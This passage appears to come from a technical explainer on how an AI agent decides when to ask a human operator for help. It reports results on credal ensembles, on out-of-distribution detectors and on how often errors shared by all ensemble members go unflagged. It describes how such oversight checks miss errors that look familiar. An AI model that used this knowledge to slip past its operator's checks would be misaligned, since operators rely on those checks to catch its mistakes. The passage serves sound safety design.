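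*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) trains each member for a different degree of change between the training data and later use. In every batch of training examples, a member learns only from the fraction it currently gets most wrong. The fractions for five members are 50, 62.5, 75, 87.5 and 100 per cent. Using 50 per cent prepares a member for conditions where difficult cases are common, and using 100 per cent is ordinary training.

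Wang and colleagues' method also changes the score. For each possible answer, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives. The score is the difference in entropy between the least and most certain predictions that fit within those ranges. They trained 20 networks on one set of photographs and measured how often images from another set, CIFAR-100, scored higher than familiar ones.

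| Training | Usual entropy score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.6% | 91.6% |
| Different assumed shifts | 91.6% | 92.5% |

Each change alone added one percentage point, so a designer with an existing ensemble could get about half the benefit without retraining it. On the other four sets of unfamiliar images, the full method gained 2.2 to 3.5 points over a standard ensemble. It was also the best at ranking doubtful cases on medical images from hospitals whose scanners were not in the training data.

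Accuracy did not fall. The averaged prediction was right 96.4 per cent of the time, against 95.7 per cent for a standard ensemble. Training five members took about 5 per cent longer, and computing the new score took roughly 60 times as long as running the networks. Wrong labels are a bigger concern, because a mislabelled example also looks like one that the member gets wrong. When the researchers corrupted 20 per cent of the labels, detection of one set of images fell from 96.6 to 88.9 per cent, though it was still better than that of an ordinary ensemble using the new score.

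For the storage agent, this training would give more weight to a few tagged snapshots that the members keep misjudging, but only if the training data includes such snapshots. Detecting pictures from another dataset is also easier than noticing that an otherwise ordinary snapshot has one unusual tag.

### When a separate detector adds more

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can trigger a request for help even when all the members agree, as in Plaut and colleagues' distance-based agent. It is most useful when the members make the same error but the novelty is detectable in the raw input, as with the tag.

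The detector needs to assess the input independently of the ensemble. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* compared an ensemble of five networks with a Gaussian process that measures distance from the training cases. All the models were trained to predict airflow around fastback cars, which have a sloping rear, and then tested on two other body shapes. The table gives the probability that an unfamiliar car gets a higher uncertainty score than a fastback.

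| Method | Notchback | Estate car |
|---|---|---|
| Five-member ensemble | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gaussian process, distance part | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Dropout, 20 runs of one network | 0.45 | 0.65 |

None of the methods could reliably tell notchbacks from fastbacks, which notchbacks resemble more than estate cars do. The ensemble did best on estate cars, though its disagreement about pressure grew by only 11 per cent while its error grew by 35 per cent. The Gaussian process measured distance between features that a neural network had extracted. If that network gives an unfamiliar car the same features as a familiar one, the distance is zero. A detector built on the members' own features can therefore miss the same differences they miss, but a simple check for tags that never occur in the record would not have this problem.

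In the example with 500 shared errors in 10,000 actions, suppose a detector flags 60 per cent of those errors and 5 per cent of the other actions. It would catch 300 errors that adding more members of the same kind could not reveal, but the operator would have to answer 475 further questions. Whether a real detector does that well depends on how many shared errors involve something visibly new. An out-of-date backup index, a habitually wrong label and a neglected aim can all occur in cases that look familiar. Neither the ensemble nor the detector would flag those cases, so the operator would have to find the errors by inspecting the backup server or auditing a random sample of approved actions.
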